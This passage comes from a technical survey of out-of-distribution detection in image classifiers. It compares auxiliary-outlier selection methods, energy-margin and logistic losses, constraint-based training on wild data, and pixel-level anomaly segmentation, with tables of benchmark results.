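| 0.5 | 2.11 | 4.03 | 32.30 |
| 0.75 | 2.91 | 5.35 | 38.56 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor result for CIFAR-100 at q = 0 to pictures in the pool that nearly duplicate CIFAR images. Such pictures rank among the hardest outliers because they are not really outliers. The pool contains few pictures like those in SVHN, and the hardest outliers worked best for that dataset. The hardest outliers worked best for all three datasets when the pool was ImageNet-RC, a shrunken version of ImageNet with far fewer near-duplicates. With that pool, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell to 15.49%.

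### Sampling near the boundary

*POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) selects outliers that the model classifies with low confidence. A linear layer with weights w turns the network's feature vector φ(x) into a number, w · φ(x), which is positive for likely outliers and negative for likely ID images. An outlier's boundary score, −|w · φ(x)|, is highest when w · φ(x) is zero, where the model assigns equal probability to both classes.

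Early in training, many different weights w fit the data about equally well. POEM therefore uses Thompson sampling, keeping a probability distribution over w and drawing one w from it before each epoch. It scores 400,000 candidates from ImageNet-RC and trains on the 50,000 with the highest boundary scores, using the two squared hinges on the energy. It then updates the distribution with features from the last four epochs. The draws vary widely at first, so the selected outliers do too, but later draws concentrate on the boundary that best fits the data.

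Ming and colleagues also tried their outlier selection with NTOM's extra-class loss. This separates the effect of the outliers from that of the loss. The figures are average FPR95 with a DenseNet.

| Selection | Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Squared hinges | 4.62 | 19.25 |
| Hardest (NTOM) | Extra class | 4.38 | 19.96 |
| Near the boundary (POEM) | Extra class | 2.81 | 17.11 |
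| Near the boundary (POEM) | Squared hinges | 2.54 | 15.14 |

On CIFAR-100, replacing NTOM's outlier selection with POEM's lowered FPR95 by 2.85 points, and switching to a squared hinge loss lowered it by another 1.97 points. The second gain is less certain because POEM's result had a standard deviation of 1.16 points over five runs. Tripling the number of random outliers lowered FPR95 only from 19.25% to 19.19%.

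Halving the pool raised POEM's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 2.54% to 4.23%, which removed most of its lead over random outliers, although Ming and colleagues describe the method as insensitive to pool size. The paper's margins, m_in = −7 and m_out = −25, are probably swapped.

Hofmann, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Hopfield Boosting for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sample outliers near the boundary more often without excluding the rest. Their method compares an outlier's features with those of stored ID images and stored outliers, and uses the similarities to estimate the probability p that the outlier is ID. It then samples outliers with weights proportional to p(1 − p), so an outlier with p = 0.5 is drawn about 25 times as often as one with p = 0.01.

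Hopfield Boosting's outlier loss is, apart from constants, the average of log p(1 − p) over the ID images and outliers in a batch, rather than a squared hinge. It falls as each image's features become clearly closer to one group than to the other. Hofmann and colleagues report an FPR95 of 0.92% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.28% for the best earlier method, and 36.60% on ImageNet, compared with 50.74%. On CIFAR-100 they report 7.94%, and give the earlier best as 11.76% in one place and 11.38% in another. The methods compared differ in both loss and sampling, so these results do not show how much the sampling contributed.

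Selecting outliers near the boundary should also give some protection against near-duplicates of ID images. NTOM with q = 0 starts with the images the model most confidently takes for ID, whereas POEM and Hopfield Boosting give those images low priority because they are far from the boundary. However, these two methods also neglect real outliers that the model confidently mistakes for ID.

### Difficulty and variety

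Training on hard outliers has some theoretical support. Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified problem in which the ID data form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. Outliers far from the cloud are of little use, because even bad detectors reject them. Selecting outliers near the edge reduces the number of ID examples needed, in one case from order d^(3/4) to order d^(1/2). For d = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number falls from 1,000 to 100. However, the proof assumes that the pool contains outliers on every side of the cloud, so the outliers must be varied as well as hard.

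Selecting outliers by difficulty alone can reduce their variety. In *DOS*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) divided a pool of 300,000 random web images into six clusters of similar pictures. A selection of the hardest outliers contained nearly twice as many images from one cluster as from another. The researchers then trained one CIFAR-100 classifier on outliers from a single cluster and another on the same number from all six, and the second had a much lower FPR95. This supports choosing varied outliers, although a single cluster is a much more extreme imbalance than the one they had measured.

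DOS selects outliers that are both varied and hard. At each training step, it takes a batch of candidate outliers, scales their feature vectors to the same length and groups similar vectors into clusters. Images with long feature vectors tend to get confident predictions, and the scaling keeps them from dominating the clustering. DOS then trains the classifier on the hardest outlier from each cluster, using cross-entropy with an extra class for outliers.

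Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100 with two pools. The table gives average FPR95 over the six usual test sets, with classification accuracy in brackets.

| Selection and loss | 300,000 web images | ImageNet-RC |
|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform target (OE) | 47.1 (74.4) | 10.0 (73.7) |
| Random, squared hinges | 37.7 (68.7) | 9.4 (72.7) |
| Hard, extra class (NTOM) | 50.2 (74.6) | 8.0 (74.8) |
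| Near the boundary, squared hinges (POEM) | 55.7 (63.4) | 6.9 (72.4) |
| Hard and varied, extra class (DOS) | 24.4 (75.5) | 3.2 (74.1) |

The value of hard outliers seems to depend on the pool they come from. With squared hinges, POEM's selection was 2.5 points better than random outliers from ImageNet-RC but 18 points worse than random outliers from the web images. Sharifi, Entesari and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar problem with the web images on CIFAR-10, where POEM had an FPR95 of 29.15%, compared with 11.26% for energy fine-tuning with random outliers. DOS did best with both pools, which suggests that hard outliers help most when they are also varied. Jiang and colleagues report that DOS also outperforms other selection methods with the energy loss.

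### Smoothing the energy around each example

The squared hinges act on the energies of the training images, but not on how quickly the energy changes around them. Two outliers can have the same energy even though a small change to one of them would push it past the detection threshold. Sharifi and colleagues therefore penalise the steepness of the energy:

L_grad = mean over ID examples of 1[E(x) ≤ m_in] · ‖∇ₓE(x)‖
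  + mean over auxiliary outliers of 1[E(x) ≥ m_out] · ‖∇ₓE(x)‖

The gradient ∇ₓE(x) measures how the energy changes with the pixels, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The new term applies only to examples that have reached their margin, where the squared hinge is zero. It excludes examples that fall short because training still has to change the energy around them. The full loss adds L_grad, with a weight of 1, to the cross-entropy and the squared hinges.

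Suppose the detection threshold is −10 and an outlier has an energy of −4. If the length of the energy's gradient is at most 2 everywhere nearby, every image within a distance of 3 also stays above the threshold. If it is at most 1, the safe distance is 6. This calculation requires a limit on the gradient throughout the neighbourhood, but training reduces the gradient only at the examples themselves. For ordinary networks, the calculation therefore motivates the training but doesn't guarantee that nearby images stay above the threshold.

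With a DenseNet and random outliers, the gradient term lowered FPR95 from 11.26% to 7.93% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.37% to 56.29% on CIFAR-100. It also improved OE and POEM. In a test with ten ImageNet classes as ID data and the other 990 as the pool, AUROC improved from 88.63% to 90.13%, but FPR95 worsened from 45.23% to 47.26%.

A second version, GReg+, clusters the outliers, as DOS does, and takes two from each cluster. The one with the lowest energy is useful for the squared hinge, and the one with the highest energy is useful for the gradient term. On CIFAR-100, this selection gave an FPR95 of 31.77% without the gradient term and 30.55% with it. Energy fine-tuning gave 64.37%, so most of the improvement came from changes other than the gradient term, including the choice of outliers and training from random weights.

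Better detection came with lower classification accuracy in these experiments. A WideResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 94.84%. Energy fine-tuning lowered it to 88.15%, or 89.55% with the gradient term. Accuracy fell to 83.06% with GReg+ and 78.90% with DOS, losses of about 12 and 16 points that would be unacceptable in most uses. Jiang and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy with DOS on CIFAR-100, so the loss may depend heavily on how the network is trained.

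### Artificial outliers

A generator can supply outliers when no suitable pool exists. In 2025, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, used about 10,000 images from a GAN that had been trained only on the ID data. They sampled it with unusually large random inputs to get images unlike the ID data, and then made these images harder to detect:

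x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓE(x))

This changes each pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the energy, so the classifier scores the image as more in-distribution. Training then applies the OE loss with its uniform target, rather than squared hinges, to the altered images. Botschen and colleagues fine-tuned a WideResNet for ten epochs, with ε = 0.5 in the main experiments.

As ε increased, average AUROC over eight test sets rose, levelled off and then fell slightly, but it stayed above that of OE with unaltered GAN images. Random changes to the pixels helped less, particularly on CIFAR-100, so the direction of the change matters. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 74.8%, compared with 75.5% for OE. The altered images lie near the classifier's boundary because they exploit weaknesses in its energy score. They still do not look like CIFAR photographs, so they are not near-OOD in content.

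Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, generate feature vectors instead of images. They find the directions in which the features of a class vary least, and move away from the class average μ along one such direction v:

z = μ + αv

A small α gives a point that looks like ID data, and a large α gives an outlier that is too easy to detect. The method therefore uses Mahalanobis distance to measure how unusual held-out ID features are, then draws α at random between the values at which z reaches the 95th and 99th percentiles of those distances. This makes the artificial outliers about as unusual as the strangest few percent of the held-out ID examples. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS, 2022) instead samples from the tails of Gaussians fitted to the features.

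These outliers enter a plain hinge on the difference between two scores:

max(0, S(z_in) − S(z_out) + m)

The paper defines the score S as the logarithm of a weighted sum of exponentiated logits. S should be higher for outliers, but with positive weights this formula normally gives high scores to ID data, so it probably lacks a minus sign. The margin m is the gap between the 95th percentile and the median of the ID scores in the batch, so it adjusts to the scale of the network's scores.

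Karzanov and Detyniecki tested the method on four near-OOD problems. Its average AUROC was 93.47%, compared with 86.21% for VOS and 84.64% for training without outliers. On unfamiliar dog breeds, its FPR95 was 0%, compared with 5% for VOS, although the ID test set had only 100 images. On eye photographs showing diseases absent from training, its FPR95 was 73%. Another test uses familiar digits in unfamiliar colours, which is covariate shift and not OOD under the usual definition. The main comparison includes no method trained on real auxiliary outliers.

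### In-distribution images in the pool

Pictures collected from the web often include some that belong to the classifier's own classes. Training on these as outliers pushes familiar images towards high energy or uniform probabilities, so an uncleaned pool may be worse than no outliers. In the SCOOD benchmark, the unlabelled pool is Tiny ImageNet, which contains some objects from the CIFAR classes. With CIFAR-10 as the labelled data, *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists an FPR95 of 50.53% for OE and 46.03% for a classifier trained without the pool.

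The paper's own method sorts the pool with two thresholds on the energy score. The classifier first trains for 30 epochs on labelled data only. The method then computes the negative energy of every labelled image and sets the thresholds from the distribution of these values. On CIFAR-10, it sorts unlabelled images as follows:

- An image with a higher negative energy than 90% of the labelled images joins the ID data, with the classifier's prediction as its label.
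- An image with a lower negative energy than 70% of the labelled images becomes an auxiliary outlier.
- Any other image is left out of training for that epoch.

Percentiles avoid the need to guess fixed energy values for each network, but they do not guarantee that images are sorted correctly. If the hidden ID images had the same energy distribution as the labelled ones when the thresholds were set, 30% of them would be treated as outliers, 10% would join the ID data and 60% would be left out. The outlier set can still be fairly pure if ID images are a small part of the pool.

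The method repeats the sorting every epoch, then trains a new network on the last selection. It applies OE's uniform-target loss to the selected outliers and uses a contrastive loss to separate the features of outliers from those of each ID class. At the end of sorting on CIFAR-10, 92.9% of the selected outliers were real outliers, and 80% of the selected ID images were real ID images. The corresponding figures were 89.8% and 14% for ET-OOD, an earlier method that sorts every image into one group or the other.

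FPR95 fell from 22.79% with ET-OOD to 13.06% on CIFAR-10, and from 76.90% to 60.37% on CIFAR-100. When no images could be left out, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 20.49%. The 13.06% may be somewhat optimistic, because the chosen percentiles gave the best result among the 27 combinations reported for CIFAR-10. Tiny ImageNet also supplies one of the six test sets, so that set does not test detection of outliers from an unseen source.

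### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020 because it contained offensive labels and images. Sharifi and colleagues cite the retraction and instead use the 300,000 random web images, which they credit to Hendrycks and colleagues. Other researchers use ImageNet-RC.

The change makes results from different years hard to compare. Liu and colleagues in 2020 and Sharifi and colleagues in 2024 both tested WideResNets on the same six kinds of outlier, with these FPR95 results:

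| ID data and method | 80 Million Tiny Images, 2020 | 300,000 web images, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, energy score without outlier training | 33.01 | 33.4 |
| CIFAR-10, energy fine-tuning | 3.32 | 13.11 |
| CIFAR-100, energy score without outlier training | 73.60 | 74.15 |
| CIFAR-100, energy fine-tuning | 47.55 | 65.62 |

The first and third rows, which involve no auxiliary outliers, have nearly the same results. After fine-tuning, the results are 10 and 18 points worse with the newer pool. The pool is probably not the only cause, because fine-tuning also reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy much more in 2024 than in 2020.

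Jiang and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison. When they replaced the web images with ImageNet-RC, the FPR95 of a CIFAR-100 network trained with the energy loss fell from 37.7% to 9.4%, a larger change than any selection method achieved within either pool. On LSUN-Resize and iSUN, FPR95 fell from 34.5% and 38.6% to zero. Both test sets, like ImageNet-RC, consist of shrunken photographs, so the network may have learned to detect traces of resizing. That cannot explain the whole improvement, because FPR95 on LSUN-Crop also fell, from 26.0% to 0.1%. But on SVHN it rose from 20.6% to 34.0%.

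ImageNet-RC sometimes does worse than 80 Million Tiny Images. On CIFAR-10 with the energy loss, Ming and colleagues obtained an FPR95 of 4.62% with ImageNet-RC and 3.38% with 80 Million Tiny Images. Using the same pool also doesn't make results comparable across papers. For the energy loss on CIFAR-100 with ImageNet-RC and a DenseNet-101, Ming and colleagues report 19.25% and Jiang and colleagues report 9.4%. A new method's advantage is therefore credible only if the same paper retrains the older methods with the same pool and network.

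## Alternatives to two fixed margins, 2022 to 2024

Energy fine-tuning needs two margins, and suitable values depend on the scale of a network's energies and its number of classes. From 2022 on, several groups proposed losses without hand-set margins or with a different kind of margin. In this work, FPR95 treats ID inputs as the positive class unless stated otherwise.

### A logistic loss on a learned function of the energy

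Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) object in *VOS* that the squared hinges require tuning two margins. Their loss passes the energy through a small network φ, which maps one number to another, and then applies the logistic loss, the standard loss for telling two groups apart.

| | ID example | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Squared hinges | max(0, E(x) − m_in)² | max(0, m_out − E(x))² |
| Logistic loss | −log σ(−φ(E(x))) | −log σ(φ(E(x))) |

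Here σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), and σ(−φ(E(x))) is the estimated probability that the input is ID. Training adjusts φ along with the classifier, so φ can adapt to the scale of the energies. If ID energies are around −11 and outlier energies around −7, φ(E) = 2(E + 9) gives ID probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. If another network's energies are twice as large, φ(E) = E + 18 gives the same probabilities. With squared hinges, someone would have to choose new margins.

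The method requires choosing a penalty weight, a rule for making outliers and the point in training at which the penalty begins, although Du and colleagues call the loss itself "completely hyperparameter-free". In a test with noisy images as outliers, increasing the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 raised FPR95 from 54.69% to 99.33%.

The outliers are artificial feature vectors, so the method requires no outlier photographs. It fits a Gaussian to the recent features of each class, with the same covariance for all classes. It then draws 10,000 vectors per class and keeps the least likely one.

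Du and colleagues compared the two losses in object detection, where a network locates and classifies each object in a photograph. The ID data were everyday objects (PASCAL VOC) or objects in driving scenes (BDD-100k), and the test outliers came from MS-COCO, another photograph collection. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the network detects the ID objects.

| ID data | Loss | FPR95 | AUROC | mAP |
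|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Squared hinges | 49.75 | 87.90 | 46.5 |
| PASCAL VOC | Logistic | 47.53 | 88.70 | 48.9 |
| BDD-100k | Squared hinges | 54.29 | 83.47 | 29.5 |
| BDD-100k | Logistic | 44.27 | 86.87 | 31.3 |

The improvement is clear on driving scenes, but on PASCAL VOC the FPR95 difference of 2.2 points is smaller than the logistic version's standard deviation of 2.9 points over three runs. Du and colleagues also don't report the margins they used for the squared hinges, so poorly chosen values could explain part of the difference.

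Learning a weight for each class in the energy mattered about as much. These experiments used learned weights because some kinds of object are much more common than others. With all the weights fixed at 1, the logistic loss had an FPR95 of 51.59% on PASCAL VOC, worse than the squared hinges, and 49.25% on driving scenes.

The comparison uses only artificial outliers, so it doesn't show which loss works better with real ones. For a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, VOS lowered average FPR95 from 33.01% to 24.87%. Liu and colleagues had reached 3.32% on the same six test sets with squared hinges and millions of web pictures. The outliers probably explain more of the difference between VOS and Liu's result than the loss does.

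### The quantity behind the different losses

In theory, the choice between these losses should not affect detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the squared hinges, an extra class and a separate ID prediction all have equivalent ideal scores, which depend only on the ratio of the ID density p(x) to the outlier density q(x). They call two scores equivalent if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Equivalent scores rank every pair of inputs in the same order, so they have the same AUROC and FPR95.

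The result assumes unlimited data, a network that can give each input any output, and training that finds the minimum.

The logistic loss orders inputs the same way as the squared hinges. Its minimum is at φ(E(x)) = log(q(x) / p(x)), so an input nine times as common among ID data as among outliers gets a value of −2.2, and one equally common in both gets zero.

OE has a different ideal score because it also depends on how clearly an input belongs to one class. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by computing different scores from a classifier with an extra class. The table gives AUROC in percent, with the average taken over six sources not used in training.

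| Training and score | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | 89.58 | 75.50 | 77.96 | 90.24 |
| Extra class, ID probability only | 97.17 | 60.96 | 73.57 | 88.48 |
| Extra class, combined with class probabilities | 90.45 | 75.34 | 78.12 | 90.23 |

Changing only the score moved the AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 14 points. Once the score included the class probabilities, the extra-class network came within about one point of OE on every source, even though it used a different loss. This supports the theorem for these two methods. Any advantage of one equivalent loss over another must come from training with limited data and real networks.

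### Constraints in place of penalties

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, removed the margins, the penalty weight and the need for clean outliers. Their method, WOODS, trains on "wild" data, the unlabelled inputs that a classifier receives in use. A share π of these are outliers and the rest are ID. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) later applied it to plant images. In place of the squared hinges, training has one quantity to minimise and two limits:

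minimise: share of wild inputs with E(x) ≤ 0
subject to: share of labelled ID examples with E(x) ≥ 0 is at most α
  mean over ID examples of [−log p(y | x)] is at most τ

The detector accepts inputs with negative energy. Katz-Samuels and colleagues set the limits α to 5% and τ to twice the original classifier's loss. These are easier to interpret than a margin of −23, since α is the share of ID inputs that the detector may reject.

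The limit on false alarms corrects for treating all wild inputs as outliers when most of them are ID. Suppose π = 0.1 and the detector rejects 5% of ID inputs. If it accepts a share a of the outliers, it accepts 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1a, or 0.855 + 0.1a, of the wild data. Because 0.855 is fixed, the detector can accept fewer wild inputs only by accepting fewer outliers.

Gradient descent cannot optimize counts, so the method replaces them with smooth versions: σ(−w · E(x)) for wild inputs and σ(w · E(x)) for ID examples, with a learned slope w. (The paper prints the opposite signs, which work only if w is negative.) Unlike the logistic loss in VOS, these terms have no logarithm. Because σ(u) + σ(−u) = 1, the calculation with 0.855 + 0.1a also applies to them. For the two-class case, Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, the solution approaches the best one obtainable with clean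 outliers. The error bound is proportional to 1/π, so rare outliers require more data.

Squared hinges return in the procedure that enforces the limits, the augmented Lagrangian method. If u is the amount by which an average exceeds its limit, the procedure adds, apart from a constant,

max(0, b · u + v)² / (2b)

The procedure updates v after each epoch and increases b if the limit is still exceeded. This hinge acts on an average over many examples instead of each example's energy. The procedure has its own settings, and the researchers tried two growth rates for b and three learning rates for v.

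The table compares WOODS with OE and energy fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, with the 300,000 web images as the outliers in the wild data. It gives FPR95 averaged over SVHN, Textures, Places365 and the two LSUN sets.

| Share of outliers in the wild data | OE | Energy fine-tuning | WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.4 | 64.9 | 59.1 |
| 10% | 73.6 | 62.7 | 54.3 |
| 20% | 64.7 | 57.5 | 50.8 |
| 50% | 53.1 | 51.8 | 47.9 |
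| 100% | 45.0 | 46.9 | 46.6 |

WOODS does best when ID images contaminate the outliers, but OE is slightly ahead when the outliers are clean. The results therefore favour using constraints for mixed data, not as a general replacement for margins. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tuned the penalty weight of energy fine-tuning but mention no search for margins suited to mixed data.

Mixing ID data into the outliers should not change how the squared hinges ideally rank inputs. With 10% outliers, the density of the wild data at x is 0.9p(x) + 0.1q(x), and its ratio to p(x) still rises with q(x)/p(x). But with margins of −23 and −5, an input that occurs only as ID data has an ideal energy of −14.5 instead of at most −23. The energy gap between pure ID inputs and pure outliers shrinks from at least 18 to about 9.5, which may make the groups harder to separate in practice.

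In an easier experiment, the outliers in the wild data came from the same source as the test outliers. With 10% outliers, average FPR95 was 19.72% for energy fine-tuning and 11.53% for WOODS. A variant, WOODS-alt, reached 7.80% by computing its score in a separate small network. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) lists the variant's figures as "WOODS", which overstates the original method's performance.

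WOODS-alt uses plain hinges with fixed margins of −1 and 1. The margins need no tuning because the separate network can scale its output freely without affecting classification. Much of the difficulty with energy margins comes from using the same logits for both classification and out-of-distribution detection.

### A margin that keeps altered images

A deployed classifier also receives familiar objects that look different, such as cars in snow. WOODS raises the energy of these inputs, as it does for all wild inputs. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect with wild data made of 40% CIFAR-10 images, 50% CIFAR-10 images with added noise and 10% SVHN house numbers. The original classifier labelled 75.05% of noisy test images correctly. Accuracy on these images fell to 52.76% with WOODS, 37.61% with OE and 20.74% with energy fine-tuning.

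Their method, SCONE, puts a margin η below zero into the limit on false alarms:

share of labelled ID examples with E(x) ≥ η is at most α

Setting η = 0 gives WOODS. A lower η forces ID energies further down, and noisy versions of ID images tend to follow.

| η | Accuracy on noisy images | Accuracy on ordinary images | FPR95 on SVHN | Share of wild data rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.76 | 94.86 | 2.11 | 58.49 |
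| −2 | 58.47 | 95.00 | 3.19 | 55.54 |
| −10 | 84.69 | 94.65 | 10.86 | 17.30 |
| −20 | 84.57 | 94.81 | 19.04 | 16.23 |
| −50 | 84.56 | 94.83 | 19.24 | 16.20 |

Bai and colleagues choose η from the last column, which requires neither labels nor clean outliers. At η = 0, the detector rejects most of the noisy images along with the house numbers. Between η = −2 and η = −10, the rejected share drops sharply because the detector starts to accept the noisy images. Bai and colleagues use the value of η just after this drop. The method is practical, but it needs wild data with enough altered images to produce a visible drop.

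They also prove a guarantee for two classes. Let g(x) be the difference between the two logits, and fix the logits at g/2 and −g/2. An energy below η then implies |g(x)| > −2η − 2 log 2. Suppose every altered image has features within a distance δ of an ID image of the same class, and g changes by at most L per unit of distance. The altered image is then classified correctly and accepted if

η < −log 2 − Lδ/2

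With L = 4 and δ = 2, the margin must be below −4.69. At η = −5, the logits of each ID image differ by more than 8.61, and altering the image can reduce this difference by at most 8. The guarantee assumes that every ID example meets the margin and has the correct label, and it depends on the fixed form of the logits. In an ordinary classifier, all the logits can rise together, so a low energy does not imply a clear prediction.

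Energy fine-tuning already has a margin for ID energies, yet it did worst on noisy images. A likely reason is that its loss strongly raises the energies of wild data. For a noisy image at an energy of −14, nine units below m_out = −5, the squared hinge with λ = 0.1 has a gradient of magnitude 1.8 with respect to energy. The corresponding gradient in SCONE with w = 1 is below 0.000001, because the sigmoid is almost flat that far from zero. SCONE's outlier term therefore has little effect on noisy images once the margin has lowered their energies.

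SCONE classifies altered images more accurately than WOODS but is worse at detecting OOD inputs. With 100 ImageNet classes as ID data, accuracy on noisy images rose from 44.46% with WOODS to 65.34% with SCONE, but FPR95 rose from 10.50% to 27.13%. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, SCONE improved on WOODS's 94.76% accuracy by only a tenth of a point, and FPR95 rose from 0.88% to 11.19%.

### A loss on the difference in energy

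Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, raise much the same objection to the squared hinges as one of Liu and colleagues' reviewers. Fine-tuning changes the constant Z that links energy to density, so lowering an input's energy does not necessarily raise its density. The difference between two energies avoids the problem because Z cancels:

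log p(x_in) − log p(x_out) = E(x_out) − E(x_in)

They therefore replace the squared hinges with an "energy-barrier" loss on pairs:

−log σ((E(x_out) − E(x_in)) / β)

(The paper omits the minus sign, but without it, minimising the loss would push the energies the wrong way.) The objection applies more to interpreting energy as a density than to the squared hinges, whose ideal ranking does not involve Z. The new loss also still has a setting, the scale β, which acts much like a margin. With β = 1, an energy difference of 5 gives a σ of 0.993 and a loss of nearly zero, while with β = 10 the same difference gives a σ of only 0.62. The loss also does not fix the overall level of the energies, which Liu and colleagues had found to drift when they trained on differences.

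Wu and colleagues make their outliers from the ID images themselves by rotating or blurring them, adding noise, cutting out or rearranging parts, or keeping only the edges. They call the results "peripheral" because their features tend to lie between those of ID images and real outliers. They prove that a real outlier has higher energy than an ID image if a nearby altered image has sufficiently high energy. This follows because the energy changes by at most B per unit of distance between features if the class weight vectors have length at most B. For example, if B = 2 and an altered image's energy is more than 6 above an ID image's, any outlier within a distance of 3 from the altered image also has higher energy than the ID image. The proof assumes that such an altered image exists for each outlier, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge may not hold for a trained classifier.

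They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for ten epochs with each loss, calling the squared-hinge version OEST and the energy-barrier version OEST*. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs.

| Test outliers | Energy score, no outlier training | OEST, squared hinges | OEST*, energy barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.05 | 77.43 | 75.22 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 82.76 | 82.71 | 85.75 |
| MNIST | 79.18 | 90.75 | 95.68 |
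| SVHN | 82.03 | 88.54 | 98.56 |
| Textures | 78.35 | 81.44 | 90.32 |
| Places365 | 79.52 | 79.03 | 82.63 |
| Average | 80.15 | 83.32 | 88.03 |

The energy-barrier loss raised the average by nearly five points over the squared hinges, mostly through gains on far-OOD sets. On CIFAR-10, the closest OOD set, both losses made detection worse, the energy barrier more so. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the averages were almost equal, at 96.22% for the squared hinges and 96.30% for the energy barrier. How much the choice of loss matters can therefore vary greatly between ID datasets, even with the same kinds of outlier.

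### A margin on confidence

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep a hand-set margin but apply it to the MSP, which lies between 0 and 1 in every network. They noticed that after OE, some outliers still get more confident predictions than ID images. Their method, MaCS, adds a term to the OE loss for batches of N ID images xᵢ and N outliers x′ⱼ:

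0.5 · max(0, m − D), where D = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ max(0, MSP(xᵢ) − MSP(x′ⱼ))²

The term is zero once D reaches the margin m. Like the entropy margin of 2018, it acts on a whole batch.

The formula printed by Tamang and colleagues has no effect on the pairs it is meant to correct, because a pair in which the outlier has the higher confidence adds nothing to D and has no gradient. The gradient is largest for the pairs that are already best separated, the reverse of a squared hinge. The margin is also easy to meet, because D divides a sum over N² pairs by only N. With N = 128 and m = 0.5, a difference in confidence of 0.0625 in every pair is enough. The code may use a different formula, and the OE part of the loss still acts on all the outliers.

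Tamang and colleagues fine-tuned with the 300,000 web images and tested on five other sources. They describe FPR95 as the share of ID images wrongly flagged, so their FPR95 figures are not comparable with the others here.

| Network and ID data | OE | Energy fine-tuning | MaCS, m = 0.5 | MaCS, best m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 6.21 | 5.88 | 5.14 | 5.14 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 42.12 | 48.93 | 41.52 | 37.54 |
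| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.96 | 12.74 | 13.29 | 10.69 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 14.86 | 14.59 | 18.35 | 11.37 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 52.68 | 63.99 | 56.88 | 49.89 |

With a fixed margin of 0.5, MaCS does worse than OE in three of these five cases. With the best margin, it does better in all five, but the researchers appear to have chosen that margin from results on the test outliers. The best values range from 0.5 to 0.9 across networks and datasets, so confining the score to a fixed range did not produce one margin that works for all of them.

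### What a logistic loss gains and loses

A logistic loss with a learned φ avoids this search because training finds the scale and the boundary between the groups. It also limits the influence of extreme errors. The table compares the push on an outlier's energy from a squared hinge with m_out = −5 and from a logistic loss with φ(E) = E + 14, which puts the boundary halfway between margins of −23 and −5. The values don't include a penalty weight.

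| Energy of the outlier | Squared hinge | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 90 | 1.00 |
| −23 | 36 | 1.00 |
| −14 | 18 | 0.50 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| −2.3 | 0 | 0.00001 |

An ID picture left by mistake among the outliers, with an energy of −50, would produce a gradient with respect to energy five times as large as an outlier at −14 under the squared hinge, but only twice as large under the logistic loss. The logistic loss therefore limits the effect of such mistakes, but it also corrects the worst errors on real outliers more slowly.

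Unlike the squared hinge, the logistic loss also has a nonzero gradient on examples that are already well separated. The gradient from each one is tiny, but most outliers in a large pool are easy, and 5,000 of them at −5 have a larger combined gradient than one at −14. If the network can separate the two groups completely, the loss has no minimum, because doubling φ always lowers it. φ or the logits can then keep growing until training ends or a penalty on large weights stops the growth.

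## Margins that vary by sample, and uses beyond standard image classification

Energy fine-tuning applies the same margin m_out and the same weight to every auxiliary outlier. This is a natural default for CIFAR, where all classes are equally common. In street scenes, however, a few classes such as road cover most of the pixels, and some datasets have a hundred times as many images of one class as of another. A classifier trained on such data also mistakes outliers for some classes much more often than for others.

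### Energy margins for pixels

A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes street scenes assigns each pixel to one of 19 classes. No class covers rocks or animals, so the network may label one as road. In *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021) proposed PEBAL, which applies the two squared hinges to the energy of each pixel.

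The outliers come from COCO, a large collection of photographs with outlined objects. Tian and colleagues took 297 images without any Cityscapes classes, cut out the objects and pasted them into Cityscapes scenes. An earlier method, Meta-OoD, trained on whole COCO images. Tian and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable because almost all the pixels in such images are outliers, and that the images don't show the object in a street scene.

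They set m_in to −12 and m_out to −6, much closer together than the −23 and −5 used for CIFAR-10. The exact values mattered little, since the main detection measure stayed within 1.4 points for m_in from −12 to −22 and m_out from −2 to −8. Fine-tuning changes only the last block of the network, which has 1.3 million weights, and lowers segmentation accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points.

### A price for abstaining

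PEBAL also gives the network an extra class for abstaining, and replaces the usual cross-entropy with

−log(p_y + p_abstain / a)

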